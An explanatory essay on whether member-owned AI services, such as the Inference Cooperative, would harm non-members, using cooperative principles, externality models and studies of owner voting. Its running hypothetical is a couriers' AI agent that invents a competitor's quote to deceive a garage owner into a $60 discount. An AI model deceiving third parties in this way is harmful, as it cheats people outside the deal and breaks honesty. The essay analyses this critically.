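# Whether member-owned AI systems would harm people who are not members

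## What member-owned AI is and what harm to non-members means

Member-owned AI is an AI service or model owned by its users, its workers or the people who supply its data, and those owners have a formal say in it. By late 2026 a handful of small organisations fit or nearly fit that description. Their advocates hold that AI run this way will be accountable to people instead of investors. The Inference Cooperative, a chat service that its subscribers govern, writes, "A tool this consequential should answer to the people who use it." But an AI also affects people who never use it and have no vote in how it is run.

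Suppose sixty self-employed couriers jointly own an AI agent, a program that can carry out a task over many steps, including writing to strangers, without a person approving each step. They set it to find cheap repairs for their vans. The agent writes to a small garage, falsely claiming that a competitor has offered to do the same job for $60 less. The garage owner, short of work, matches the invented price. A courier pays $60 less and the garage owner earns $60 less, but of the two, only the courier has a say in how the agent behaves next time.

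An investor-owned firm, whose shareholders vote in proportion to the capital they supplied, could run the same agent and get the same discount, so the case is not evidence against cooperatives in particular. The relevant question is whether member ownership makes the garage owner more or less likely to be told the truth, or makes no difference.

### Cooperatives and their outsiders

The owners of a cooperative are the people who use it, work in it or supply it, and each usually has one vote, however much they buy or invest. KPMG, in slides explaining cooperatives to blockchain projects, says that a cooperative ties both votes and economic rights to active participation, while a corporation belongs to its investors.

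Who counts as a non-member, or outsider, depends on the type of cooperative. Shoppers own a consumer cooperative such as a grocery, and its employees and suppliers may have no vote. In a worker cooperative, the staff have the votes and the customers are non-members. A producer cooperative belongs to the independent businesses that sell through it, such as dairy farmers who share a creamery. Its non-members include the people who buy the butter and often the creamery's workers.

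Some cooperatives, called multi-stakeholder cooperatives, try to include several of these groups as members. Subvert, a music platform, has a nine-seat board with three seats for artists and two each for labels, supporters and workers. A majority takes five votes, so no group can pass a decision alone. Such cooperatives leave out fewer people, but they still leave out some. For example, a songwriter whose song someone else uploads without permission has no seat at Subvert.

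The International Cooperative Alliance, the worldwide federation of cooperatives, publishes seven principles that many cooperatives include in their own rules, as Employment Commons LCA does in its *Bylaws*. Two of these principles concern non-members. "Voluntary and open membership" means that anyone who can use the cooperative's services and is willing to accept the duties of a member may join. "Concern for community" commits cooperatives to the sustainable development of their communities through policies that their members approve.

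Neither principle helps the garage owner much. He does not drive a courier van, so he has no use for the service and does not qualify for membership. If the couriers admitted him anyway, he would have one vote in sixty-one. Concern for community might help him, but the couriers decide who belongs to their community and what they owe it. Another of the seven principles, democratic member control, directs the managers' attention to the members.

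### The Inference Cooperative

The clearest example of member-owned AI, and one of the newest, is the Inference Cooperative, which Nathan Schneider founded in the autumn of 2026. Schneider teaches at the University of Colorado Boulder and co-leads Metagov, a research network on online governance. The cooperative is named after the part of the AI business it takes on. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, as distinct from training the model. In *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den*, Schneider (2026) explains that he chose inference because training needs a lot of capital up front, whereas the cost of inference grows with use, so a small group can pay for it out of dues. He registered the web address in late September and had a basic chat service running within a day or two, built from open-source tools with the help of an AI agent.

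Members choose their monthly dues, starting at $5, and many pay $15. Every member gets a vote and the same $15 of monthly credit, so someone who pays $5 can use three times what they put in. Heavy users can buy more credit. The Inference Cooperative acknowledges that the dues scale will have to change as usage grows, and leaves the members to decide how.

The preliminary charter gave Schneider all the power, on condition that this change once the cooperative had 50 members. It reached that number in about a month, and the members then agreed to a new charter that lets them adopt binding policies and dismiss Schneider as general manager. "They haven't yet, but they could," he writes. Members also decide prices and which models to offer. On 25 November 2026 they approved the remit of a working group on computing infrastructure. According to the Inference Cooperative's *Compute Working Group*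 page, members must also approve any change to that infrastructure. If they reach no consensus on a proposal, the group goes dormant until there is demand for it.

The cooperative has a weaker legal basis than its charter suggests. Its fiscal sponsor is Metagov, a nonprofit that Schneider helps to lead. A fiscal sponsor usually holds a project's money and signs its contracts. Schneider fairly calls the cooperative "functionally" member-governed, since the members' powers appear to rest more on Metagov honouring the charter than on cooperative law. A vote to remove him as general manager would not remove him from Metagov, which legally houses the project. Nothing suggests that he would resist such a vote, but if he did, the members might lack the legal protection that members of an incorporated cooperative have.

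The cooperative trains no models and instead relies on open-weight models, many of them from China, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify them. Members pick a service according to what they care about. They can choose one that runs in encrypted enclaves (sealed areas of a processor whose contents even the cooperative cannot read), one that runs on renewable power, or one that uses models developed by public institutions. Members therefore mostly govern which of other people's models and servers to use.

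They have less say over the cooperative's own AI agents. Inference Cooperative's *Agentic systems* lists four and who may instruct each. The most powerful, which runs the service day to day, takes instructions only from the general manager and one other named account. Any member in the infrastructure chat room may ask a second agent questions, and it can look things up and reply but cannot touch files. A third helps with design work. The fourth writes public posts for the social network Bluesky, so it deals with outsiders more directly than the others. It can publish a post only after the general manager has approved that exact draft. This is a safeguard against misleading posts, but it depends on one person's judgement, not a vote.

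None of the four negotiates on anyone's behalf. The couriers' agent is closer to something a member might build alone, because membership includes an API, an interface that lets a member's own software call the models. Schneider reports that members are already building apps and using the service to navigate government bureaucracies. These uses involve dealings with people outside the cooperative, though nobody has recorded any harm from them.

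Some harm to non-members comes from the models the cooperative uses, which Schneider concedes are "still stained by stolen data and dirty energy". The non-members harmed include writers whose work developers took without permission and people who live near the power stations. He expects the cooperative to demand better as its purchasing power grows. For now, fifty members paying $15 each bring in $750 a month, which is too little to influence suppliers of models or electricity.

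### Projects close to the definition

The Public AI Inference Utility is probably a nonprofit, although Schneider, who also advised its founders, describes it as a consumer cooperative. Public AI's own *About us* describes the Utility as a nonprofit, open-source project with Metagov as its fiscal sponsor and funding from Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Public AI Inference Utility*, a directory entry from March 2026, also lists it as a nonprofit, with Metagov as its parent. The founders may at some stage have planned a cooperative.

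The Utility gives the public access to models built by public institutions, chiefly Switzerland's Apertus. It launched in September 2025 and, by Public AI's count, drew more than 15,000 users in its first week, far more than the Inference Cooperative serves. Donated computing time and advertising subsidies support the free service. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) promises openness about funding and the selection of models, and invites national communities to decide on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. This gives the public some influence, but users get no shares and no vote on who runs the organisation, so the Utility is better understood as a related public-interest service than as a case of member-owned AI.

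co/core, which the software maker Graze released in June 2026, has the opposite gap. People lend one another the computers they have at home to run open models. The accounting uses tokens, the small pieces of text in which AI services measure work. A new user starts with a million. When somebody spends 1,000 tokens on a request, 950 go to the owner of the machine that did the work and 50 go into a common pot, which co/core pays out each month to all active users. Graze traces this payout to the dividend of the Rochdale cooperative, which returned surplus to the members who had traded with it.

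co/core's users share in the proceeds, but it is less clear what say they have in the rules. According to the project's website, quoted in Belshaw's *An AI (compute) cooperative*, anyone unhappy with the exchange is free to set up another on the same open standard. This right to leave can put pressure on managers, but it does nothing for outsiders, who have nothing to withdraw. The project is also at an early stage. Graze calls it an experiment and warns against using it for confidential work. Belshaw and Watson (2026) report in *FIELD STATION experiment #001, revised* that they had planned to test co/core with a group but then chose a different tool, which splits a single model across the computers in a room.

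READ-COOP, a European cooperative society based in Innsbruck, is older than any of these. It runs Transkribus, a service that turns handwritten historical documents into searchable text. Its members include archives, libraries, universities and individual scholars. Users can train recognition models on their own transcriptions, so members' influence goes further than in the other examples and extends to how models are made. But the field is narrow, and a bad result is more likely to be a misread document than a non-member being cheated.

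There may soon be more to study. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium, which promotes cooperative ownership of online services, put AI on the agenda of its 2026 gathering in Thailand (Co-operative News, *Co-ops and their allies gather in Bangkok to shape AI*, 2026).

### Externalities and the two kinds of alignment

Economists would call what happened to the garage owner an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who did not agree to it and whom nobody compensates or charges for it. Smoke from a factory is the usual example. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) applies the idea to AI, and its examples include a system that manipulates consumers into buying goods on false pretexts. The couriers' agent does the same thing from the buyer's side. The garage owner accepted the price because of a lie, so his acceptance does not settle whether he agreed to the cost.

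However, an outsider can lose out without being wronged. If the agent had truthfully offered the garage all sixty vans in return for a lower price, the garage would have earned less on each job, and a rival garage would have lost customers. Economists call the rival's loss a pecuniary externality, because it works through market prices. Korinek and Balwit point out that societies generally permit such losses. Two corporations can do each other great damage with competing AI systems and still stay within norms that nearly everyone accepts. Here, harm to non-members means a loss that they did not agree to and that such norms do not excuse. Losses from deception count as harm under this definition and losses from hard bargaining mostly do not, but many cases in between are disputed.

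Adding up gains and losses can also fail to reveal harm. In the couriers' case, $60 moved from one party to another and the total stayed the same. Korinek and Balwit warn that the usual formulas for social welfare can miss moral considerations that do not depend on consequences, and a duty not to lie is one of them.

Their main distinction concerns whose goals an AI pursues. Direct alignment means that a system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever it does to others. Social alignment means that its goals take into account the welfare of everyone it affects. Two of their examples illustrate the difference. In the first, Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and wants it free of racial bias, but the program picks up race from names and addresses and discriminates anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the program does not do what Ted wanted. In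 the second, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, learns that it is polarising their politics, and changes nothing. The system does what Mark wanted, so it is directly aligned but not socially aligned.

If the couriers are appalled to learn of the invented quote, they are like Ted, and clearer instructions or better testing may solve the problem. If they don't mind and are happy to have the discount, they are like Mark. Better engineering would then only make the agent better at deceiving people on their behalf, so the remedy has to come from the law or from somebody with the standing to object.

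Unlike Ted and Mark, a cooperative is a group, and Korinek and Balwit allow for that. They describe social alignment at widening levels, from a club or company to a country to humanity, and hold that an AI serving the collective interest of everyone with a stake in a corporation is socially aligned at the level of that corporation. By the same reasoning, a member-owned AI that treats all its members fairly is socially aligned at the level of the cooperative, which is an achievement because many AI services fail to put their own users' interests first. But to people outside the group, the members together are the operator, so serving them well is direct alignment, and the garage owner is in the same position whether the agent serves one courier or sixty.

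How an outsider fares depends on how much the members care about outsiders. Let B be the members' gain from some action, H the cost to outsiders, and w the weight that members give to a dollar an outsider loses, from 0 for indifference to 1 for perfect impartiality. Member ownership changes who chooses w but doesn't determine its value. Members who think it through will approve the action when B is greater than w × H, whereas on a plain count of costs and benefits, society would want it only when B is greater than H. For example, an action that gains the members $60 and costs outsiders $90 leaves society $30 worse off, but members will approve it whenever w is below two-thirds.

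Schneider's *An inference cooperative for academic AI* proposes that American universities jointly own an AI service, elect its board and receive the service at cost. Schneider hopes that its servers will be placed where they do not burden local communities, but he leaves that decision to the cooperative's leadership, so the neighbours of a data centre would have to rely on the universities' goodwill. Under the original plan, students would have had to rely on it too, because they would use the service every day while their universities held the votes. After readers raised this point, Schneider added that students should elect representatives to the board from the beginning, but nobody has proposed seats for the neighbours.

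### From members' wishes to the AI's conduct

Member ownership changes what the garage owner hears only if the members want it to. In the couriers' case, they must want honest dealing enough to give up $60 for it. A group may also have no consistent preference. Korinek and Balwit recall the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet's result that majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a cooperative is choosing between cheap, private and green servers. Ann ranks cheap first, then private, then green. Ben ranks private first, then green, then cheap. Cleo ranks green first, then cheap, then private. Cheap beats private by two votes to one, private beats green by two to one, and green beats cheap by two to one, so every option loses to another. The Inference Cooperative avoids this problem by letting each member choose a service individually. This prevents conflict among members, but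 a member who picks a provider with dirty power still exposes people who had no say in the choice to the smoke.

Members must then take part, because a policy that most of them favour may never pass if few vote for it. They must also keep control as managers, sponsors and lenders gain influence, and the handover at 50 members is only an early test of that. Finally, their decisions must change what the AI does. Couriers who vote for honesty gain little if the model they rent, trained by a distant company, still invents quotes.

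The last three conditions give effect to members' wishes, whether kind or selfish. A well-attended vote and a responsive model protect the garage owner if the couriers care about him, but he is safer if few of them vote when they want the discount even if it harms him. People who expect member ownership to reduce harm and people who expect it to shift harm onto outsiders therefore disagree mainly about what members want. Those who expect little difference mostly doubt that the last three conditions will be met.

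The Inference Cooperative is too young to settle any of these questions, so most of the evidence comes from older cooperatives such as farms, shops and credit unions. That evidence is useful for judging whether members vote and whether managers escape their control, which depend on how people behave in organisations. It is a poor guide to the last condition because a dairy cooperative, for example, has never had to govern a product that writes its own messages to strangers.

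## The case that member ownership would reduce harm to outsiders

Supporters of member-owned AI argue that AI does harm because of who owns it. In their October 2025 essay *Cooperative AI?*, Scholz and Tortorici object that campaigns for fairer and more transparent AI do not change who controls it, so their demands reach boardrooms only as "polite suggestions". In their view, companies such as Google and Amazon have a financial interest in surveillance, replacing workers and collecting users' data. They want the communities AI affects, not shareholders, to make decisions about it. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Scholz and Mark Esposito add that ethical guidelines cannot override a business whose ownership, suppliers and technology all serve profit.

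In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. They write from post-growth economics, a school that rejects rising GDP as a goal for wealthy countries. They argue that if an economy does not serve human wellbeing, the AI that companies build within it probably won't either. Their remedies include democratic ownership, such as worker cooperatives, and not-for-profit companies. They cite research suggesting that both kinds of firm respond better to people's needs and to environmental problems than for-profit firms owned by shareholders.

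There are three arguments for this view, and each could be right even if the others are wrong. The first is that a cooperative has no investors demanding profit, the second is that its members live with the consequences of their decisions, and the third is that outsiders can join if they want to.

### No investor demands profit

Removing investors should help most where profit is the only reason for the harm. In Korinek and Balwit's example, Mark's social network polarised its users' politics because holding their attention made money. If the users owned the network, they would have less reason to keep themselves scrolling, and people who never used it would also benefit from calmer politics. Scholz and Esposito give the real example of Animorph, a British worker cooperative that makes augmented-reality tools for people with dementia. They credit worker ownership for Animorph's refusal to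 make money from its patients' vulnerability. The patients have no votes, so this would be a benefit to outsiders. But Scholz and Esposito do not compare Animorph with an investor-owned firm in the same field, and its founders might have behaved as well under another form of ownership.

The couriers' agent is a harder case for this argument, because the lie to the garage owner earned investors nothing and got the couriers the cheap repairs they wanted. Members of a cooperative can want lower prices, higher wages or more money for their milk, and they can get any of these at others' expense. Competition adds to the temptation. Scholz and Tortorici cite the socialist Rosa Luxemburg's warning that cooperatives selling in the same markets as capitalist firms would have to manage themselves as harshly. They also report that some cooperatives have managed delivery drivers for Amazon on exploitative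 terms.

A not-for-profit rule goes further than member ownership because it stops members from paying themselves the surplus, though they can still take it as lower prices. O'Neill and colleagues treat the two as separate features and would like AI companies to have both, but they are not sure that this is enough. They reason that everyone has a stake in AI, not only the employees of particular companies, so there is also a strong argument for nationalising its development or giving it to an international institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. This is a large concession, because if everyone has a stake, a cooperative of users or workers excludes nearly all stakeholders.

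### Members live with the consequences

In *Solidarity AI*, its statement for the November 2026 Bangkok conference, the Platform Cooperativism Consortium asks "what changes when the people who live with it make those calls". Co-op News, in *Platform co-op movement to hold Solidarity AI conference in Bangkok*, quoted the organisers, who described the alternatives as government by "distant systems of power" or by "the communities who live with its consequences".

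The Consortium's own examples include people who are affected by an AI system but may not be able to join the organisation that runs it. A farmer whose price depends on an AI system or a care worker whose shifts it plans could join a cooperative that owns it, but a transgender person whom a system flags at an identity check has no obvious cooperative to join. For such cases, the Consortium wants communities to have a legally binding right to refuse a system, and oversight that is independent of whoever runs it. Both measures would protect outsiders without making them members.

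When members share in the harm, they have a selfish reason to prevent it, and outsiders benefit as a by-product. Kwok, Spiro and van Benthem (2025), in *Firm Ownership and Pollution*, calculate how strong that reason is for a company's shareholders, and the same arithmetic applies to a cooperative's members. If a firm in a society of N people adopts a safeguard that costs c, its owners pay in proportion to their shares, and everyone in the society, owner or not, gains b.

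Society as a whole gains N × b and spends c. The safeguard is therefore worth having when N × b > c, and dividing both sides by N × c gives

b/c > 1/N.

Now suppose that the firm has K owners with equal shares. Each pays c/K and gains b, so each votes for the safeguard when b > c/K, which is the same as

b/c > 1/K.

There are never more owners than people, so 1/K is at least as large as 1/N. The owners reject every safeguard for which b/c lies between the two, although society would accept it. The difference shrinks as K approaches N, and if everybody owns an equal share of the firm, its owners want exactly what a well-meaning planner would want.

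In a society of one million people, a safeguard that costs $1 million and is worth $5 to each person should clearly go ahead, because its total benefit is $5 million. Whether the owners approve it depends on how many of them there are.

| Number of equal owners | Each owner pays | Each owner gains | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $5 | Reject |
| 50 | $20,000 | $5 | Reject |
| 50,000 | $20 | $5 | Reject |
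| 250,000 | $4 | $5 | Adopt |

The decision changes at 200,000 owners, where each would pay exactly $5. With more owners than that, the safeguard passes, even though nobody in the model cares about anyone else.

In other words, a cooperative counts only the benefit to its own members, which is K/N of the total. This safeguard is worth five times its cost, so a cooperative would adopt it out of self-interest only if members made up more than a fifth of the people it protects. The Inference Cooperative had 50 members when it adopted its new charter. In a society of a million, a cooperative of that size would adopt a safeguard out of self-interest only if the safeguard was worth more than 20,000 times its cost.

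Kwok and colleagues point out that N depends on how far the harm travels, so it is not always the population of a country. Suppose that 50,000 people in a town of 100,000 own a data centre whose generators pollute the local air. The members are half of the people who breathe that air, so they will pay for any filter whose benefit to the town is more than twice its cost. The carbon dioxide from the same generators affects about eight billion people, and only one in 160,000 of them is a member. The members therefore have almost no selfish reason to reduce it, and a tenfold increase in membership would hardly change that. The argument works much better for a neighbourhood's noise and smoke than for harm that spreads around the world, and much of the harm from AI may spread that way.

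The argument so far also applies to investor-owned companies. One with 250,000 equal shareholders would adopt the safeguard too. But companies seldom have equal shareholders, and in the model a proposal passes only when its supporters hold more than half the shares. If one investor held 51% of a company and 300,000 people held the rest equally, the investor would have to pay $510,000 for a $5 benefit and would vote no. Each of the others would pay about $1.63 for the same benefit and would vote yes, but they would lose because together they hold only 49% of the shares.

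Under one member, one vote, they would win by 300,000 to one. The model's voting rule matches a cooperative's only when every member has the same stake, and in many cooperatives stakes differ. At the Inference Cooperative some members pay $5 a month and others $15, so a safeguard financed from dues would cost some members three times as much as others, though each has one vote. When stakes differ, equal votes either make a safeguard easier to pass or make no difference, because the half of the members with the smallest stakes can never hold more than half of the total. Equal votes can also make a safeguard too easy to pass, since members who pay almost nothing towards it may vote for one that costs more than it is worth.

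Cooperatives cannot guarantee many owners, but they can prevent one large owner from deciding for the rest. This gives the case for them real support, though how much it matters in practice is less certain. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton about the model, Van Benthem says that it applies to externalities other than pollution, but he considers regulation much more effective than voluntary action by shareholders. He is interested in shareholders' votes partly because governments, including the US government, have been withdrawing rules.

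### Anyone may join

In the model, open membership, one of the seven cooperative principles, can lead a cooperative to adopt a safeguard it would otherwise reject. Suppose a cooperative of 150,000 members is considering the same safeguard. Each member would pay $6.67 for a benefit of $5, so they reject it. After another 100,000 people join, the cost per member falls to $4 and the members approve it. The newcomers change the result by sharing the cost, without having to persuade or outvote anyone.

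Kwok and colleagues show that bringing in new owners is a more reliable remedy than spreading shares among the existing ones. In one of their examples, six people own a firm, and the owner with the decisive vote holds 20%. The largest owner, with 33%, gives that person six percentage points. Ownership is now more equal, but the decisive owner holds 26%, would pay more for any safeguard, and so rejects some that would previously have passed. If the shares go instead to somebody who had none, the firm never becomes less willing to adopt safeguards and may become more willing.

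But the result requires people to be able to join in large numbers. Scholz and Tortorici doubt that they always can, because someone needs a bus to join a bus cooperative and livestock to join a cattle cooperative. They cite a 2022 study of American worker cooperatives in which white men held a disproportionate share of the capital and leading positions. In South Africa under apartheid, the state backed white farmers' cooperatives, which denied black workers any ownership. An AI service that costs $5 a month is easier to join, but only for people who have a use for it, which still leaves out the garage owner.

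### Members who care about other people

The members discussed so far are entirely selfish. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) models owners who also care about other people. Each owner puts a weight w, between 0 and 1, on the welfare of everybody else, and w can be very small. A company does harm h unless it spends d on cleaner equipment. No single owner suffers noticeably from the harm, so owners lack the selfish motive to prevent it that members had in the previous model.

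A sole owner would bear the whole cost and would pay it only if w × h > d. With r equal owners, each loses only d/r. Everyone else gains h, less the remainder of the cost, which falls on the other owners. An owner therefore votes to clean up when

w × [h − (1 − 1/r) × d] > d/r.

As the number of owners grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the bracket approaches h − d. With enough owners, each gives up little by voting to clean up, so any owner whose w is above zero does so whenever h is greater than d, which is when society gains from it. If most owners have a w above zero, a majority vote produces the best result for society.

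Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with the American chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 chose to release a toxic substance into the Ohio River rather than burn it. Burning it would have cost $19 million, and the pollution did an estimated $350 million of damage. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont, so burning would have cost them $3.8 million. They would have favoured it only if they valued a dollar of other people's welfare at more than about one cent. Somebody with $500,000 spread across the whole American stock market would have lost 19 cents, so almost any concern for other people would have been enough for them to favour burning. The calculation is hypothetical, as there is no evidence that the family took part in the decision.

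By the same reasoning, the cooperative of 50,000 could approve the safeguard it rejected. Each member would pay $20 and get $5 in benefits, a net loss of $15, while everybody else together would gain about $4 million. A member who valued a dollar for somebody else at more than four millionths of a dollar would vote yes.

However, this result depends on members caring no more about one another than about strangers, and the cooperative movement encourages them to care more. If members care about each other's money as much as their own, each will weigh all 50,000 losses of $15, or $750,000, against a gain to outsiders of $4.75 million. They will then vote for the safeguard only if they value an outsider's dollar at more than about 16 cents. That is well short of impartiality, but it is about 40,000 times the weight that was enough before. Solidarity among members can therefore make a cooperative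 less generous to everyone else. Broccardo and colleagues acknowledge that whose welfare people take into account depends on what they regard as their community, but their model assumes that this community includes everyone the pollution affects.

This kind of conscience would not help the garage owner either. Suppose the couriers vote on whether to forbid invented quotes, and each stands to lose a $60 discount. Garages would gain exactly what couriers lost, so h equals d and the ban would have no net benefit for a concerned member to weigh. Even a perfectly impartial courier would be indifferent, unless they also counted the damage such lies do to trust. Most couriers would vote for honesty only if they thought lying was wrong regardless of its effect on the total.

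People do sometimes vote that way. Broccardo and colleagues mention the Quakers of Philadelphia, whose yearly meeting in 1758 required members to stop holding slaves. The Quakers acted on principle, and freeing their slaves cost them a good deal of money. This may be the best precedent for what supporters of member-owned AI hope for, because an organisation bound its own members for the sake of people who had no vote in it. But the Quakers were a religious society with strong shared convictions, and subscribers to a chat service may have little else in common.

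### Owners who vote through others and owners who vote themselves

One test of whether owners act to prevent harms they share is the behavior of universal owners, investors who hold a small part of nearly every large company for years. If one company's pollution damages the business of others, a universal owner loses money on its shares in those others, so it should want the pollution to stop even if it cares only about money. In the model of Kwok and colleagues, owners suffer as residents instead, but both arguments assume that owners who share in a harm will vote against it.

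*Do universal owners vote to curb negative corporate externalities?* (Brière, Pouget and Ureche-Rangau, 2019) examines how 213 American fund families, groups of investment funds under one manager, voted on 13,108 shareholder resolutions at 2,352 companies between 2013 and 2016. It counts a family as a universal owner if it held more than 2,000 different stocks and sold less than 35% of its holdings over three years. The six families that qualified, including BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, managed 43% of the money in American fund families by 2016.

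The six supported 14% of environmental and social resolutions, while the average family supported 30%. After allowing for differences in size, age, fees and type of fund, Brière and colleagues found that universal owners' support was lower than other investors' by 18 percentage points on environmental resolutions, 33 on social ones and 25 on executive pay, although the theory predicts that it would be higher.

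Universal owners were also 21 points less likely to support other resolutions on governance and finance, so part of the gap seems to come from a reluctance to oppose management on any subject. Brière and colleagues suggest that a conflict of interest explains this reluctance, because large fund managers also sell services, such as running pension schemes, to the companies they vote on. The six also differed widely, with Vanguard supporting 1% of environmental and social resolutions and Northern Trust 29%. *Blackrock vs Norway Fund at Shareholder Meetings* (Brière, Pouget and Ureche-Rangau, 2020), which compares two very large investors, supports the theory more. It concludes that universal ownership appears to give investors a reason to oppose externalities, as do the wishes of the people whose money they manage.

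For cooperatives, the most important feature of these votes is that fund managers cast them, rather than the savers whose money was at stake. There is a hint in the 2019 study that savers might have voted differently. Fund families with more of their money in socially responsible funds, a rough sign of what their clients wanted, were more likely to support resolutions on externalities. The political leanings of the families' chief executives made no measurable difference. Brière and colleagues therefore raise the possibility of letting clients cast the votes.

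A Dutch pension fund for shop workers, Pensioenfonds Detailhandel, has tried something close to that. It has over a million members, who cannot move their pensions elsewhere. *Investor Democracy* (Bauer, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a binding vote on whether the fund should stop, maintain or expand its impact investing, which means lending to projects with a social or environmental purpose. The fund told members that this could reduce their pensions. Of the 13,619 who took part, leaving aside those with no opinion, 47.9% voted to expand it and 15.6% to stop. The board then committed to raising these investments from €300 million to €1.2 billion. *Get Real! Individuals Prefer More Sustainable Investments* (Bauer, Ruof and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier binding vote at a pension fund, in which two-thirds of participants were willing to have their fund put more pressure on companies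 over sustainability.

These votes are better evidence about member ownership than the record of BlackRock or Vanguard, because the voters would bear the cost themselves and most of the beneficiaries were strangers to them. The results are encouraging, but the 13,619 who voted were little more than 1% of the membership. The researchers adjusted the results to match the members' social make-up, but people who care about a subject may be more likely to vote on it, and the adjustment cannot correct for that. A slightly smaller pension decades from now may also be easier to accept than a higher repair bill today.

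Before the vote, 49 randomly selected members spent three days questioning experts and debating with one another. Their willingness to give up returns for sustainable investing did not change, but their reasons did. The share who reasoned from fixed principles fell from 34.9% to 9.3%, and the share who judged by results rose from 20.9% to 44.2%. Bauer and colleagues attribute this shift to better knowledge, and for investments, where results are what matters, it probably is an improvement. The same shift among the couriers could be worse for the garage owner, because it could weaken the one motive that would make them vote for honesty.

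### When members do not share the harm

The argument that owners will protect outsiders out of self-interest depends on the assumption that harm falls equally on owners and everyone else. Kwok and colleagues make this assumption for simplicity but recognise that it is often false. If a factory's owners live in another country, for example, they may personally gain nothing from cleaning it up. Van Benthem says that such owners have "the worst incentives ever" to vote for a safeguard.

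In the earlier example, a cooperative of 250,000 adopted a $1 million safeguard. If the $5 benefit went only to the other 750,000 people, society would still gain $3.75 million, but each member would pay $4 and get nothing, so a selfish member would vote no. Recruiting more members who also gain nothing would lower each member's share of the cost but give none of them a reason to pay it. Selfish members could also reject the safeguard if they benefited, but less than outsiders did. If members gained $1 each and outsiders gained $5, the cooperative would need more than a million members before each one's share fell below $1, and the society has only a million people.

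Some of the harm from AI falls on members and outsiders alike, as the model requires. Members who live near a data centre breathe the same air as their neighbours, and members of a town's social network live with the same local politics as people who never log in. A lie to a garage owner is different because it earns the couriers $60 and does them no harm. When harm falls only on outsiders, the members' only reason to prevent it is concern for other people.

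## The case that member ownership would shift harm onto outsiders

In the earlier example, 250,000 selfish members refused to pay for a $1 million safeguard because its benefit of $5 each went only to the 750,000 people outside the cooperative. New members change that result only if they are victims of the harm themselves. If everyone pays an equal share, the safeguard passes once 250,001 victims have joined, because they outnumber the original members and the cost has fallen to $2 each. But a third of the victims have then had to join an organisation they may have no use for, and they pay half the cost of stopping a harm they did not cause.

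People who expect member ownership to shift harm onto outsiders argue that members and shareholders want different things. Shareholders want profit and have no particular wish for anyone to use the service more. Members want to use it themselves, cheaply and as much as they like. If every use harms somebody outside, members may do more damage than owners who would rather sell less at a higher price, even if the members are no greedier.

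### A cooperative and the people downstream

In *Conflict and consensus in a theory of firm ownership with public goods*, Abrardi, Colombo and Mori (2018) work out when member ownership would shift harm onto outsiders. Their model has three groups: people who buy a product, people who do not buy it but are affected by its use, and investors, who care only about money. In one example, a community empties untreated wastewater into a river, which does not harm that community but pollutes the water of another downstream.

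In the model's simplest case, users harm only one another. Suppose the residents of a neighbourhood own the incinerator that burns their rubbish. A household that throws out one more bag breathes only a small part of the extra smoke, so if the price covers only the cost of burning, everyone throws out too much. But the residents also vote on the price, and when they vote, they have to consider how it will affect everybody's rubbish, and so all the smoke in the neighbourhood. The model assumes that residents are alike and share any profit equally, so the same price is best for all of them. They choose a price above cost, which works like a tax on smoke that they pay to themselves. This gives the best possible outcome for the neighbourhood, even though nobody in it cares about anyone else.

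Let V be what one more unit of a product is worth to its user and c what it costs to supply. Let m be the harm that the unit does to each of the n members, and h the harm it does to all outsiders together. V falls as people use more, and supply stops growing at the following points:

| Who decides | Supply stops when |
|---|---|
| Competing firms | V = c + m |
| A cooperative of all the users | V = c + n × m |
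| A planner who counts everyone | V = c + n × m + h |

Competing firms supply too much because each buyer considers only the harm to themselves. The cooperative counts the harm to all its members but leaves out h, the harm to outsiders. It supplies as much as the planner would if everyone harmed is a member, since h is then zero, but too much if outsiders are harmed.

A monopoly owned by investors also ignores h, but it restricts supply to keep its price high, so the people downstream get less pollution. When h is large enough, society can be better off with the monopoly than with the cooperative.

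The good result for the neighbourhood depends on the members being all alike and running the firm without managers. In *Pricing and Price Regulation in a Customer-Owned Monopoly*, Doni and Mori (2014) found that a customer-owned monopoly generally serves society better than an investor-owned one, but that neither of the two most common ways of sharing profit leads to exactly the right price. They conclude that customer-owned firms need price regulation too.

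### How much harm it takes

An example with invented numbers shows how severe the harm would have to be. Suppose people buy Q units of an AI service when the price is P = 100 − Q dollars. Each unit costs $20 to supply and does h dollars of harm to outsiders but none to users.

A cooperative of all the users charges $20 and supplies 80 units. Its members gain the difference between what the units are worth to them and what they pay, which is ½ × 80 × 80 = $3,200. A monopoly that supplies Q units makes a profit of (80 − Q) × Q, which is highest when it supplies 40 units at $60 each. Its investors then make $1,600 and its customers gain $800, for a total of $2,400. If each unit does h dollars of harm to outsiders, total welfare is 3,200 − 80h with the cooperative and 2,400 − 40h with the monopoly.

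| Harm per unit (h) | Best supply for society | Total with cooperative | Total with monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 80 | $3,200 | $2,400 |
| $10 | 70 | $2,400 | $2,000 |
| $20 | 60 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| $30 | 50 | $800 | $1,200 |
| $40 | 40 | $0 | $800 |

The monopoly is better once h exceeds $20, the cost of supplying one unit. That is a lot of harm, but the threshold is this high only if the cooperative is as efficient as the monopoly. Colombo, Abrardi and Mori (2016), in *Customer Ownership and Quality Provision in Public Services under Asymmetric Information*, show that a cooperative may be less efficient because it is under less pressure to compete on costs. If its costs were $30 a unit instead of $20, it would supply 70 units and the total would be 2,450 − 70h. The monopoly would then be better once h exceeded about $1.67.

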